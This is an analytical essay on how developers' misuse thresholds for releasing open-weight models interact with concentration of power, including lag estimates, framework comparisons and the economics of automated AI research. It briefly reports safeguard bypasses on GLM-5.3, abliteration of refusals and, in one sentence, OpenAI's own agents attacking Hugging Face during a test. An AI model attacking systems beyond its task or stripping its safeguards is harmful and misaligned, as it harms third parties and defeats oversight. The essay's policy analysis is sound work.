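# Misuse-based release thresholds and the AI capabilities that confer power

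## Open weights, release thresholds and the question of timing

A company that has built a large AI model can publish it for anyone to download, or keep it on its own servers and sell access. The main safety concern in that choice is misuse. Developers test whether a new model would help someone carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack, and several have published safety frameworks, which are policies that set thresholds and the rules that apply when a model reaches one. A misuse threshold is a level of capability at which the developer judges that the model could help someone cause severe harm, and stricter rules apply.

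People also fear that whoever holds a very strong model will gain too much power. An ability is power-relevant if, combined with resources such as computing power, it could give its holder a large and lasting economic, military or political advantage over others. Such abilities include automated AI research, large-scale intellectual work and persuasion, and they overlap only partly with the abilities that matter for attacks. Publishing a model makes misuse easier but, on one common view, also makes it harder for anyone to dominate others. So a rule that developers wrote with attackers in mind also affects who gets to hold the strongest models, and much depends on when it starts to restrict releases.

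### Weights and access

A model's weights are the numbers it has learned in training. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, describes them as the parameters that let a model turn an input into an output. To answer a question, the model does arithmetic with these numbers. Kimi K3, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *On Kimi K3* by the blogger thezvi. Training a model of that size is very expensive, but copying the finished file costs little, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model.

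Users of a closed model never get its weights (the model's parameters). They use it through a web page or an API (a channel by which one program uses another over the internet), and the model runs on the company's computers. The company can therefore watch for abuse, refuse requests, close accounts or switch the model off. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the model outside the developer's control.

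Open-weight releases provide less than open source usually does. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders can use and alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. The weights are the part that matters for misuse and power.

### Why a release is permanent

Once a developer releases a model's weights, others can copy them and run the model on private machines where no one can monitor it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for dangerous abilities, and its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists what the developer gives up on release: detecting misuse, improving safeguards as weaknesses emerge, controlling who has access, and withdrawing the model.

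The remaining safeguard is whatever caution the developer trained into the model, and users can remove it. They can fine-tune the model, training it a little further on data they choose, or "abliterate" it, removing its tendency to refuse requests. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that a search for "abliterated" on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, returns more than 8,000 models. Licences do not help much either. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Chinese military users had adopted Meta's open models although the licence forbade it.

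The same permanence is a large part of what users like about open weights. AISI lists as a benefit that an open model gives users a base no provider can change or discontinue. The argument about power relies on this permanence, because a government or rival company that holds the weights can't lose the model overnight, as it could if it depended on a closed one.

The harm a permanent release does depends on what attackers already had, so the relevant measure is marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and tools make possible. A case from 2026 shows how people apply the idea. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model able to build sophisticated cyber exploits from start to finish on its own, and gave access only to trusted defenders. About five months later, its researchers examined GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from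 the Chinese company Z.ai with strong abilities of the same kind. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. They conclude that the release significantly increases what malicious actors can do, though they grant that defenders can use it too.

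Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it is not a neutral judge of the size of that increase. The form of its reasoning is still sound, but once GLM-5.3 is out, a second open model with the same abilities adds much less risk. A developer that goes by marginal risk may therefore release a model in November that it would have held back in August, only because another developer released one first.

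### The counterweight argument

The counterweight argument is the claim that published weights limit concentration of power by giving many actors models close to the best. It needs three premises:

1. Good models spread. Not long after a closed model sets a new mark, a published one reaches it.
2. Many actors can use the published models.
3. Wide use limits what any single holder of a better model can do with its lead.

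CSET makes a modest version of this argument, confined to the AI industry. It says that open models let more actors use AI and do research without relying on a handful of rich technology companies, which makes an excessive concentration of power less likely or less severe.

The second premise looks stronger than it did two years ago. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that almost nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese open model that drew wide attention in January 2025, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can handle many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. Open models can also be cheaper to run. In AISI's long simulated cyberattacks, a run cost about $85 on Anthropic's Opus models and an estimated $46 on GLM-5.2 or $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro, based on the developers' list prices.

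But CSET notes that many actors lack the computing power to run or adapt open models at scale. A small firm may download the same file as a state with its own data centres, but only the state can run a million copies. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters does not fit on a laptop, and people limited to consumer hardware wait longer for frontier performance, up to a year according to an August 2025 estimate listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

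The third premise has the least evidence behind it. CSET lists how far open models distribute power more evenly in industry as a question that still needs research. A company with a slightly better model plausibly cannot dictate terms to customers who have a decent free alternative. It is much less clear whether this holds when the company is using the better model to speed up its own research.

Even if all three premises hold today, the argument works only if developers keep publishing models until they have published the ones that matter for power. Suppose developers publish every model up to some capability level and none beyond it, because the next level would help attackers. If the capabilities that confer power lie above that level, the first premise doesn't hold for the models the argument is about, even though it holds for all the others.

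### How far behind published models are

Researchers have measured only the first premise, which concerns the open-weight lag, or the time open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. They estimate the lag by taking an open-weight model's score and finding when closed models reached that score.

Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measured how far open models lagged behind closed ones on each day from January to May 2026, using an index that combines many benchmarks. They found an average lag of four months. They used a generous rule that counts an open model as having caught up unless the older closed model is significantly better. If the open model's score has to be strictly higher, the lag is six months. Epoch's previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

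AISI reported in July 2026 that open-weight models trailed closed ones in cyber abilities by four to seven months, down from the six to ten it had measured through most of 2025. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. The upper figure comes from simulated networks where a model must carry out a whole attack, including a 32-step intrusion that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on these networks as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI regards the second comparison as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks.

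Figures published since then point in different directions. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models on Epoch's cyber index. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), published on 3 December, used a general index and found a much shorter lag for the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind at its release.

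Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. Epoch AI warns that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune harder for the public tests. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which relied partly on private tests, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind across five fields. AISI put the same model five months behind on its short cyber tasks. The Decoder suspects CAISI of a political agenda and notes that an independent index shows the gap between American and Chinese models holding roughly steady, while CAISI sees it widening.

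A more important problem for the question of power is that all these estimates compare published models with closed models that outsiders can test. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A company that wants to use a model for its own advantage also does not have to release it. The lead that matters for power could therefore be much longer than the lag these estimates show.

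A lag in months shows when closed models were where open ones are now, but not how far closed models have advanced since. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from June, when GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, while the best closed model already scored 60. CAISI likewise judged GLM-5.2 probably the most cyber-capable open model at its release, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. thezvi, who guessed in the summer that Kimi K3 was about six months behind, remarked that the lag had fewer months in it than before "but the months are denser now."

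The lag may also grow. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from late November, gives nine months as a possible lag for Chinese models, because of tighter American rules on renting out advanced chips and stronger defences against distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. That figure is a press forecast, not a measurement. For 2026 as a whole, a fair working estimate is that the best published models trail the best closed models on sale by three to seven months, with the gap in cyber abilities towards the upper end.

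### Two dates

In Raschka's figures, the lag was 64 days when Kimi K3.1 Pro was released and had grown to 93 days by 3 December, 29 days later, because no better open model had appeared. If nobody publishes anything stronger, the lag grows by a day every day. Existing copies keep working after publication stops, so they remain a counterweight, but they don't improve as the closed models do.

The outcome therefore depends on when publication of the strongest models stops because of misuse concerns and when holding the best model begins to confer power. The first date can come before, after or at the same time as the second.

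If publication stops before models become power-relevant, the public is left with models too weak to matter, and the misuse threshold has removed the counterweight without anyone deciding that it should. If models become power-relevant long before publication stops, developers publish the models that confer power along with the rest, and many actors already hold them when the threshold takes effect. If the two dates are close together, the outcome depends on how far published models lag behind closed ones. If the lag is four months and holding the best model becomes power-relevant on 1 January, stopping publication on 1 March leaves a best published model that matches the closed models of the previous November and falls short. If publication stops on 1 July instead, the best published model matches the closed models of March, and outsiders have something to work with. The counterweight can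 therefore exist only if power-relevance comes before the end of publication by more than the lag.

Neither date is as exact as this suggests, because abilities develop gradually and no authority decides for all developers when publication ends. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely publish, after minimal evaluation, a model that another thinks too dangerous to open. Anthropic's restraint over Mythos Preview delayed open access to that kind of ability by about five months. The first date is therefore the day the last developer near the frontier stops publishing.

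### Whose decisions a threshold changes

Most of the leading American models would stay closed even without a misuse threshold. In Epoch AI's data, the strongest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are available only through an API. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which scored about 141 on Epoch's index, on 5 August 2025. Two days later it released GPT-5, which scored 150, without publishing its weights. These companies earn their money by selling access, and CSET lists lost revenue among the things a developer risks when users can choose an open model over a paid one. Safety may also be a reason for keeping the weights closed, but the commercial motive is enough without it.

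A misuse threshold makes a difference only for developers who would otherwise publish their models' weights. In 2026 these are mainly Chinese companies such as Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. They also include the French company Mistral, which released the weights of its Large 4 model in November (PYMNTS, *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*), and the American companies Nvidia and Reflection (PYMNTS, *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*). More than 70 companies signed a letter in July urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights, CBS News reports. Google signed it but does not release the weights of its own best models.

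## What developers' release thresholds test for

A misuse threshold has four parts: a threat actor (whoever might misuse the model), a harm, the uplift (the extra help the model gives), and a limit on how much uplift is acceptable. Changing any one part changes which models count as dangerous. A model that teaches biology students what every specialist already knows may exceed the limit if the threat actor is a student, but is far below it if the actor is a specialist.

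### Two thresholds taken apart

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for each kind of danger. A model at the High level makes an existing route to severe harm significantly easier, and a model at the Critical level creates a new route. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

In OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry, the threat actor is a novice, meaning "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". The harm is an attack with "known biological or chemical threats", so help with inventing new ones belongs to the Critical level. The uplift is "meaningful counterfactual assistance", which OpenAI measures against unlimited access to the tools of 2021. A model reaches the threshold if this help enables the novice to create the weapon, but not if it only saves the novice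 some reading.

OpenAI's High threshold for cyber does not specify a threat actor. A model reaches it if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do so by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. OpenAI is concerned about a much larger volume of familiar attacks, enough to upset the balance between attackers and defenders. The threshold depends partly on the word "reasonably", which two honest testers could interpret differently.

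One of the cyber thresholds in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is more specific. It covers a model that finds and exploits flaws in popular software that teams of human experts would take a month or more, on average, to find, and that does so at much lower cost or in much less time. Someone still has to estimate how long the human teams would take, but the threshold at least defines what testers are estimating.

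Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets separate thresholds for known and novel chemical and biological weapons, and each assumes a different threat actor. For known weapons, the threat actor has a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. For novel weapons, it is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. The model must substitute for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, and the harm must be at least as bad as COVID-19. Because the threat actors differ, a model could cross the threshold for known weapons long before the one for novel weapons. Anthropic revised the threshold for novel weapons in May (Anthropic, 2026).

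Measuring uplift also requires a baseline, because help counts only if the threat actor could not have got it elsewhere. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses a world without generative AI, and Meta uses one without general-purpose AI. These baselines don't change when new models are released, so a developer can find that its model gives a novice dangerous uplift even though a free model already gives the same help. The companies consider current models later, when they decide what to do about a model that has crossed the threshold.

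No test directly measures whether a model has reached one of these thresholds. OpenAI runs automated tests with preset scores that suggest a model may have reached a threshold, and an internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the results with other evidence. The group can ask for slower work, such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model. OpenAI's leaders can reject the group's recommendations. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below the capability level itself, so that it has a warning before a model reaches that level. Two companies with identically worded thresholds could still disagree about whether the same model has reached them.

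### Four frameworks compared

OpenAI's text, from April 2025, is the oldest of the four, and the company has been planning to replace it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in a coming model, Astra. On 18 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. In the breach, OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face during a test in July.

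OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December, so the April 2025 wording is still the only known statement of its thresholds. In October it did rewrite its Model Spec, a separate document on how its models should behave, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Its practice has also changed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to customers. It also describes safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use, and gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model OpenAI has held back.

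The other three are more recent. Anthropic's version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. Google DeepMind's version 3.1 dates from April, and the company still listed it as the latest in late July. Meta announced its second version on 8 April in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*. The numbered security levels in the table follow a scale from RAND, an American research organisation, on which a higher number means protection against more capable thieves.

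| Developer | Capabilities with a threshold | Deployment safeguards | Security of the weights | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biology and chemistry; cyber; AI self-improvement | At High in biology and cyber, before external release; in cyber, also before large-scale internal use | At High in all three areas | At Critical, until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and security |
| Anthropic | Known and novel chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research in key fields | For weapons, filters on requests and answers, with exemptions for trusted users; for the rest, monitoring and alignment tests | For weapons, at least the existing controls; for automated research, projects aimed at far stronger security | Firm only if Anthropic clearly leads with a highly capable model |
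| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber; harmful manipulation (exploratory); AI research; stealth, at a lower tier | Review of the remaining risk before external release; for AI research and stealth, also before high-risk internal use | Level 2+ for misuse, 3 for accelerated AI research, 4 for automated AI research | No flat halt; further development requires adequate security |
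| Meta | Cyber; chemical and biological weapons; loss of control, including through autonomous AI research | At High, release only once safeguards bring the risk down to moderate | Tighter access controls from High upwards | At Critical, development continues only if the risk is acceptable |

All four companies have thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, but they differ on other risks. Only Google DeepMind has a threshold for manipulation, and OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list in 2025. A developer can evidently restrict a model even when no written threshold requires it. Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, but in April it limited Mythos Preview, which has strong cyber abilities, to trusted defenders.

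Commitments to halt development are weaker than they used to be. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated comparison, lists conditions for halting development in the policies of eight companies, including these four. In the current policies, only OpenAI's Critical level requires an outright halt. Meta's previous policy, the *Frontier AI Framework*, committed the company to "stop development" of a model at the critical threshold if it could not mitigate the risk. Meta now promises to continue only if safeguards reduce the risk. This may have the same effect, but it treats continued work as the default.

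Anthropic made the larger change. Its 2025 policy allowed it to deploy a model that had passed a threshold only if the required safeguards were in place. Since version 3, in February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic will do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow those recommendations alone. It argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful will set the pace of development.

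Anthropic still commits to delaying development and deployment, but only if it has, or will soon have, a model past its automated AI research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it believes it no longer has a significant lead. The commitment is meant to contain catastrophic risk, but it would also slow the company when its lead is largest.

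### Why crossing a line tends to keep weights private

A model past any threshold in the table needs safeguards that rule out publishing its weights, though none of the thresholds comes with an explicit ban.

OpenAI lists three ways to show that malicious users could not do severe harm with a model. The model might refuse to help and withstand attempts to trick it, monitors might catch abusers before they do too much damage, or OpenAI might limit access to people it has reason to trust. All three depend on OpenAI running the model, so none of them works once the weights are published. Google DeepMind also cites the loss of safeguards as a reason to guard its own weights.

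The security rules push the same way. A company that must guard a file against thieves can hardly post it online.

Developers also test a model more severely if they plan to publish its weights. OpenAI treats the release of an existing model's weights as a change that can require a new assessment. Its testers try to match what an attacker could do with the access provided, which includes fine-tuning when the weights are published. Developers can still sell access to a hosted model they find to be dangerous if they add safeguards, but a model intended for publication usually has to stay below the threshold even after testers have trained it to be as dangerous as they can.

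Meta rates a model Critical if its deployment could uniquely enable an attack scenario and no mitigation would work "in the proposed deployment context". Meta could therefore rate the same model High if it planned to offer it as a hosted service and Critical if it planned to release it openly.

A threshold tends to keep weights private but doesn't guarantee it, because there are exceptions. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous system with weaker safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must then confirm that this does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. The last condition makes the exception nearly useless for open weights. If the other developer has published its weights, it is hard to see how OpenAI could do the same and still claim to be more protective, unless it had first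 removed the dangerous knowledge from the model.

Google DeepMind allows itself more discretion. In judging a release, it considers whether other public models have similar abilities and few safeguards, because its own model would then add little risk. It can also accept weaker security if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks, and it acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. A wider spread of power is one possible benefit of publication, so Google DeepMind could take the counterweight argument into account here, though it isn't required to.

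### AI research and the balance of power

Automated AI research is the only power-relevant capability on all four lists. OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind include it mainly because of fears about losing control of AI or about someone else getting hold of the model.

A model meets OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. It meets the Critical threshold if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would recognise this by either a superhuman research agent or a new generation of model arriving in a fifth of the time the same progress took in 2024, with that pace lasting several months. OpenAI fears that new abilities and risks, including risks to human control of the system, would then appear faster than its staff could find and contain them.

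At the High level for self-improvement, OpenAI requires only security for the model's weights. OpenAI could either sell such a model to everyone or keep it for its own researchers under this threshold, although the choice matters a great deal for power. Publishing the weights is the only way of sharing the model widely that the threshold hinders.

Meta classifies autonomous AI research as a loss-of-control risk. In its scenario, development speeds up until new abilities emerge faster than the company can evaluate them. In Meta's account, the harm begins with a failure to understand the model, and that failure would be the same at any company.

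Google DeepMind is more concerned with theft. It has one level for models whose use has made AI progress substantially faster, and a higher one for models that could fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, at roughly the same cost. Google DeepMind warns that a threat actor with unrestricted access to such a model and enough computing power could soon reach far more dangerous abilities. It recommends security level 4 for full automation but only security level 3 for acceleration, partly because it expects acceleration to come from whole systems of models and workflows, which would make the weights alone less useful to a thief. If that is right, published weights would also give outsiders less help in catching up than is assumed in the counterweight argument.

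Anthropic goes further. Its threshold for automated research covers fields in which fast progress could threaten international security or cause "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power". It gives energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself as examples, though for now it tests only for AI research. The threshold has two triggers:

- Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs.
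- AI progress doubles in speed, and automation is a plausible reason for much of the increase.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. At the doubled rate, the gain in a year would be nine times nine, or 81-fold.

Anthropic also includes company insiders among the threat actors. It recommends that any developer at this threshold be able to argue that malicious insiders could not use the models to cause catastrophic harm. The controls would have to cover everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". This is the closest any of these frameworks comes to a rule against concentrated power.

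Anthropic's recommendation still does not treat concentration of power itself as the harm. The controls are meant to stop insiders from getting around the company's usage policy. Nothing in the recommendation clearly applies to a company whose leaders agree, within that policy, to use automated research to overtake everyone else. The main remedies, better security and closer internal monitoring, might stop a single executive from seizing the models or a foreign state from stealing them, but they leave the capability with the company that built it. Anthropic also recommends these insider controls to the industry as a whole and cannot promise to meet the recommendation alone.

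None of the other three companies has a risk category for concentration of power. Google DeepMind mentions "structural risks" alongside misuse and misalignment, and writers on AI policy often use that term for harms that arise from how AI changes relations between states or companies. But its reasons for guarding the weights concern threat actors obtaining them and society's ability to govern such models.

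The selection criteria help explain the gap. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Meta uses four similar criteria but does not list measurability separately. A decisive advantage, a lead so large that rivals acting together could no longer check its holder, might well be impossible to remedy. But it would be hard to measure in advance, and OpenAI defines severity by deaths, injuries and economic damage. Wealth and influence can become concentrated in one company without any of these. Meta acknowledges that some catastrophic harms fail its criteria because they unfold gradually or people can partly repair them, and it leaves those to other processes. A developer could apply such criteria in good faith without considering who ends up with the power.

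### The lists in law

Alongside the companies' frameworks, there are now two legal texts: California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code that developers can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices line up with both texts (OpenAI, 2026).

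The EU Code specifies four systemic risks for developers of the most capable models to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind's list is similar. Concentration of power is not among the four, but the Code also has developers look for further risks under headings such as public security and society as a whole, which are broad enough to include it.

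California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk more narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user. The casualty figure is far below OpenAI's thousands, so the law covers smaller disasters, but it does not cover harm that builds up gradually. A company could lawfully use its models to take over one industry after another without causing any single incident of this kind.

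Anthropic has its own definition of catastrophic risk, separate from California's. It covers the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems". These harms could include an extreme concentration of power, which is consistent with the mention of the global balance of power in Anthropic's research threshold.

### How OpenAI cleared gpt-oss for release

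OpenAI had to apply its thresholds to open weights in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss. It published its reasoning the same day in *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, by Eric Wallace, Olivia Watkins and three colleagues. The researchers assumed that someone would try to modify the published model to cause harm, so they first tried to do this themselves. They call their method malicious fine-tuning, which means further training intended to make the model as capable as possible at harmful work.

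They did this in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model on them, with web browsing, by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. For cybersecurity, they had the model write and run code to solve capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

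The tuned gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already placed below the High level in both fields. gpt-oss might slightly increase what open models could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to release the model.

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o3 to test whether it reached the High threshold. If o3 is below High and the most dangerous version of gpt-oss that OpenAI could make is weaker than o3, then gpt-oss is below High too, and OpenAI need not show that any safeguard would survive publication. OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with other open models to assess marginal risk, and could accept a small increase in biological capability because attackers already had open models that were nearly as good.

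OpenAI was right to tune gpt-oss before release to test it, because anyone can retrain the model and testing the refusals of the untouched version would have revealed little. But the "worst case" in the paper's title is only the worst that one team could produce in 2025. OpenAI's own framework treats any one-time attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound, because methods keep improving. If a later test of gpt-oss gives a worse result, OpenAI can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

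The marginal comparison has a different weakness. Each new open model can pass because it is only slightly more dangerous than the last. After ten such releases, the total increase may be large, even though nobody approved an increase of that size. The o3 comparison guards against this because it uses a fixed threshold, but only for developers that have such a threshold and keep to it.

OpenAI did not maliciously tune gpt-oss for AI self-improvement, the remaining category in its framework. The gpt-oss model card, the technical description released with the model, reported that the ordinary model was below High in this category too. That result does not show how much a company or government with plenty of computing power could have improved the model's research ability by training it further. The study also did not measure how much gpt-oss would help such an actor keep up with the leading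 developers, which the counterweight argument depends on.

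## Automated AI research and mass cognitive labour as sources of power

OpenAI tested gpt-oss by looking for the worst thing one user could do with it. That method can reveal dangerous abilities, but it misses those that are harmless in each use and can still shift power when one actor has far more of them than everyone else. Translating a contract, fixing a bug and doing the accounts hurt nobody, but a company that could do all of a country's office work for little more than the cost of electricity would have more power over that country than any employer has ever had.

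### What makes a capability power-relevant

A power-relevant capability can give an actor a large and lasting advantage only if the actor has much more of it than others and has the resources to use it. If every firm can automate its accounting equally well, accounting gets cheaper and no firm gets ahead. The definition includes resources because a model has no effect until someone runs it. The word "lasting" excludes advantages that rivals can copy within weeks, such as a clever trading strategy.

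A tester can measure how much a model would help a novice make a toxin by examining that model alone, and the result does not depend on how many companies have it. To judge how much power the model would confer, the tester would also need to know what rivals have, how many chips each side owns and how quickly the rivals could catch up.

Some abilities are dangerous but confer little power. Instructions for a nerve agent would make a small cult far more dangerous but add almost nothing to the power of a state that already has an arsenal. Automated accounting, by contrast, can confer power while posing little danger. AI research is harder to place because it consists mostly of harmless steps, such as writing code and launching training runs, yet developers tend to classify its automation as a danger. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes automated research as something that could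 amplify biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks. It could also increase one company's lead without any attack or accident.

### The research loop

AI models help researchers find better training methods, which produce more capable models from the same chips. Those models then help find still better methods. Each cycle could be faster or slower than the last, depending on how quickly good ideas run out and whether shortages, mainly of computing power, slow the work.

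This is usually called recursive self-improvement, but people disagree about what the term covers. METR (2026), an organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI, notes that some writers use it for any feedback, while others reserve it for progress without humans. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) instead defines "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress keeps getting faster even if the supply of human researchers and chips stays fixed.

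Their model tracks algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little computing power it takes to train a model of a given ability. If efficiency doubles, the same model needs half the computing power. Progress accelerates by itself when

*a* + *b* × *c* > 1

where each letter is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% rise in another:

- *a* is the direct effect of algorithmic efficiency on the rate of new improvements, since earlier ideas can make later ones easier or harder to find.
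- *b* is the effect of model capability on the rate of new improvements.
- *c* is the effect of algorithmic efficiency on model capability.

If the sum is 1, efficiency grows at a steady percentage rate. Below 1, growth slows, and above 1 it speeds up. Economists have found that *a* is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, which is why those industries need ever more researchers to keep the same pace. For AI, the sum also includes *b* × *c*, because the product can help with the research.

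Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into three terms whose product must exceed 1. The first is the return to research effort, which is about 1 because efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. The second is the effect of efficiency on capability, which is about 6.5 on a scale they build from Epoch AI's capabilities index. The third is how much a better model adds to research effort, which hardly anyone has measured. It would have to exceed 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index would have to raise research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

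Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is about 9% per point. Their starting point is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies disagreed about whether AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's figure is very likely too high, and faster human work raises total research effort by less, because research also needs computing power. But an average over 16 points hides any recent rise in the effect, and they think it is rising. In a description published by METR, where two of them work, they call the calibration "very loose".

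A loop below the threshold can still speed up research considerably. At 9% per point, the three terms multiply to just under 0.6. Each 1% of progress therefore leads to almost 0.6% more, which leads to another 0.3% or so, and the series adds up to between 2% and 2.5%. Progress would eventually be more than twice as fast as without feedback, but its speed would then level off.

### Whether a lead grows

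The model describes a single developer but also has implications for a race. Suppose two companies have equal staff and chips, but the leader's algorithms are twice as efficient. If the sum in the condition is 1.2, the leader's efficiency grows about 15% faster than the follower's, and the gap widens without any further effort. If the sum is 0.8, it grows about 13% more slowly, and the follower catches up.

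Real companies don't have equal resources, and a leader can use its lead to get more. Cunningham and colleagues add feedback loops in which a better model earns revenue that buys chips and data. These loops could keep a company ahead even if its research loop is too weak to accelerate on its own. They also warn that a small gap in technical skill between companies or states could become a large gap in power. Rivals can narrow the gap with ideas they get from publications, departing staff and models they can study. A published model also helps a follower's researchers directly, so it offsets the leader's advantage better than a product that only competes for customers.

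How much automated AI research helps a follower depends on the follower's computing power. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and 10% on final training runs. A follower could download a model that does the work of a thousand extra AI researchers and still lack the computing power to run their experiments.

New algorithms may also be worth more to developers with more chips. In another estimate they cite, algorithmic progress in the main phase of training was about 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the largest models but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Over three years, that is nearly 16-fold for the largest developers and a little over threefold for a small laboratory. If this pattern continues, publishing the methods along with the weights would still leave small laboratories at a disadvantage. But it may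 not continue, since researchers may have found large-scale methods mostly because funding was concentrated there.

Cunningham and colleagues also consider the possibility that progress speeds up only in narrow abilities. AI is best at improving things that can be scored quickly and clearly, such as the speed of a piece of code. A developer could advance rapidly on such tasks while its models got no better at running a company or advising a general. It would then have trouble turning its research lead into power.

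### How much AI research AI already does

Most evidence of how far the loop has progressed comes from the companies in it. Anthropic rates its research and engineering tasks on a scale from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where it works with no human involved. At level 3, AI does large pieces of work under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a brief instruction while a human supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the share of Anthropic's AI research and development at level 4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Over 90% was at level 3 or above, and Anthropic found no area at level 5.

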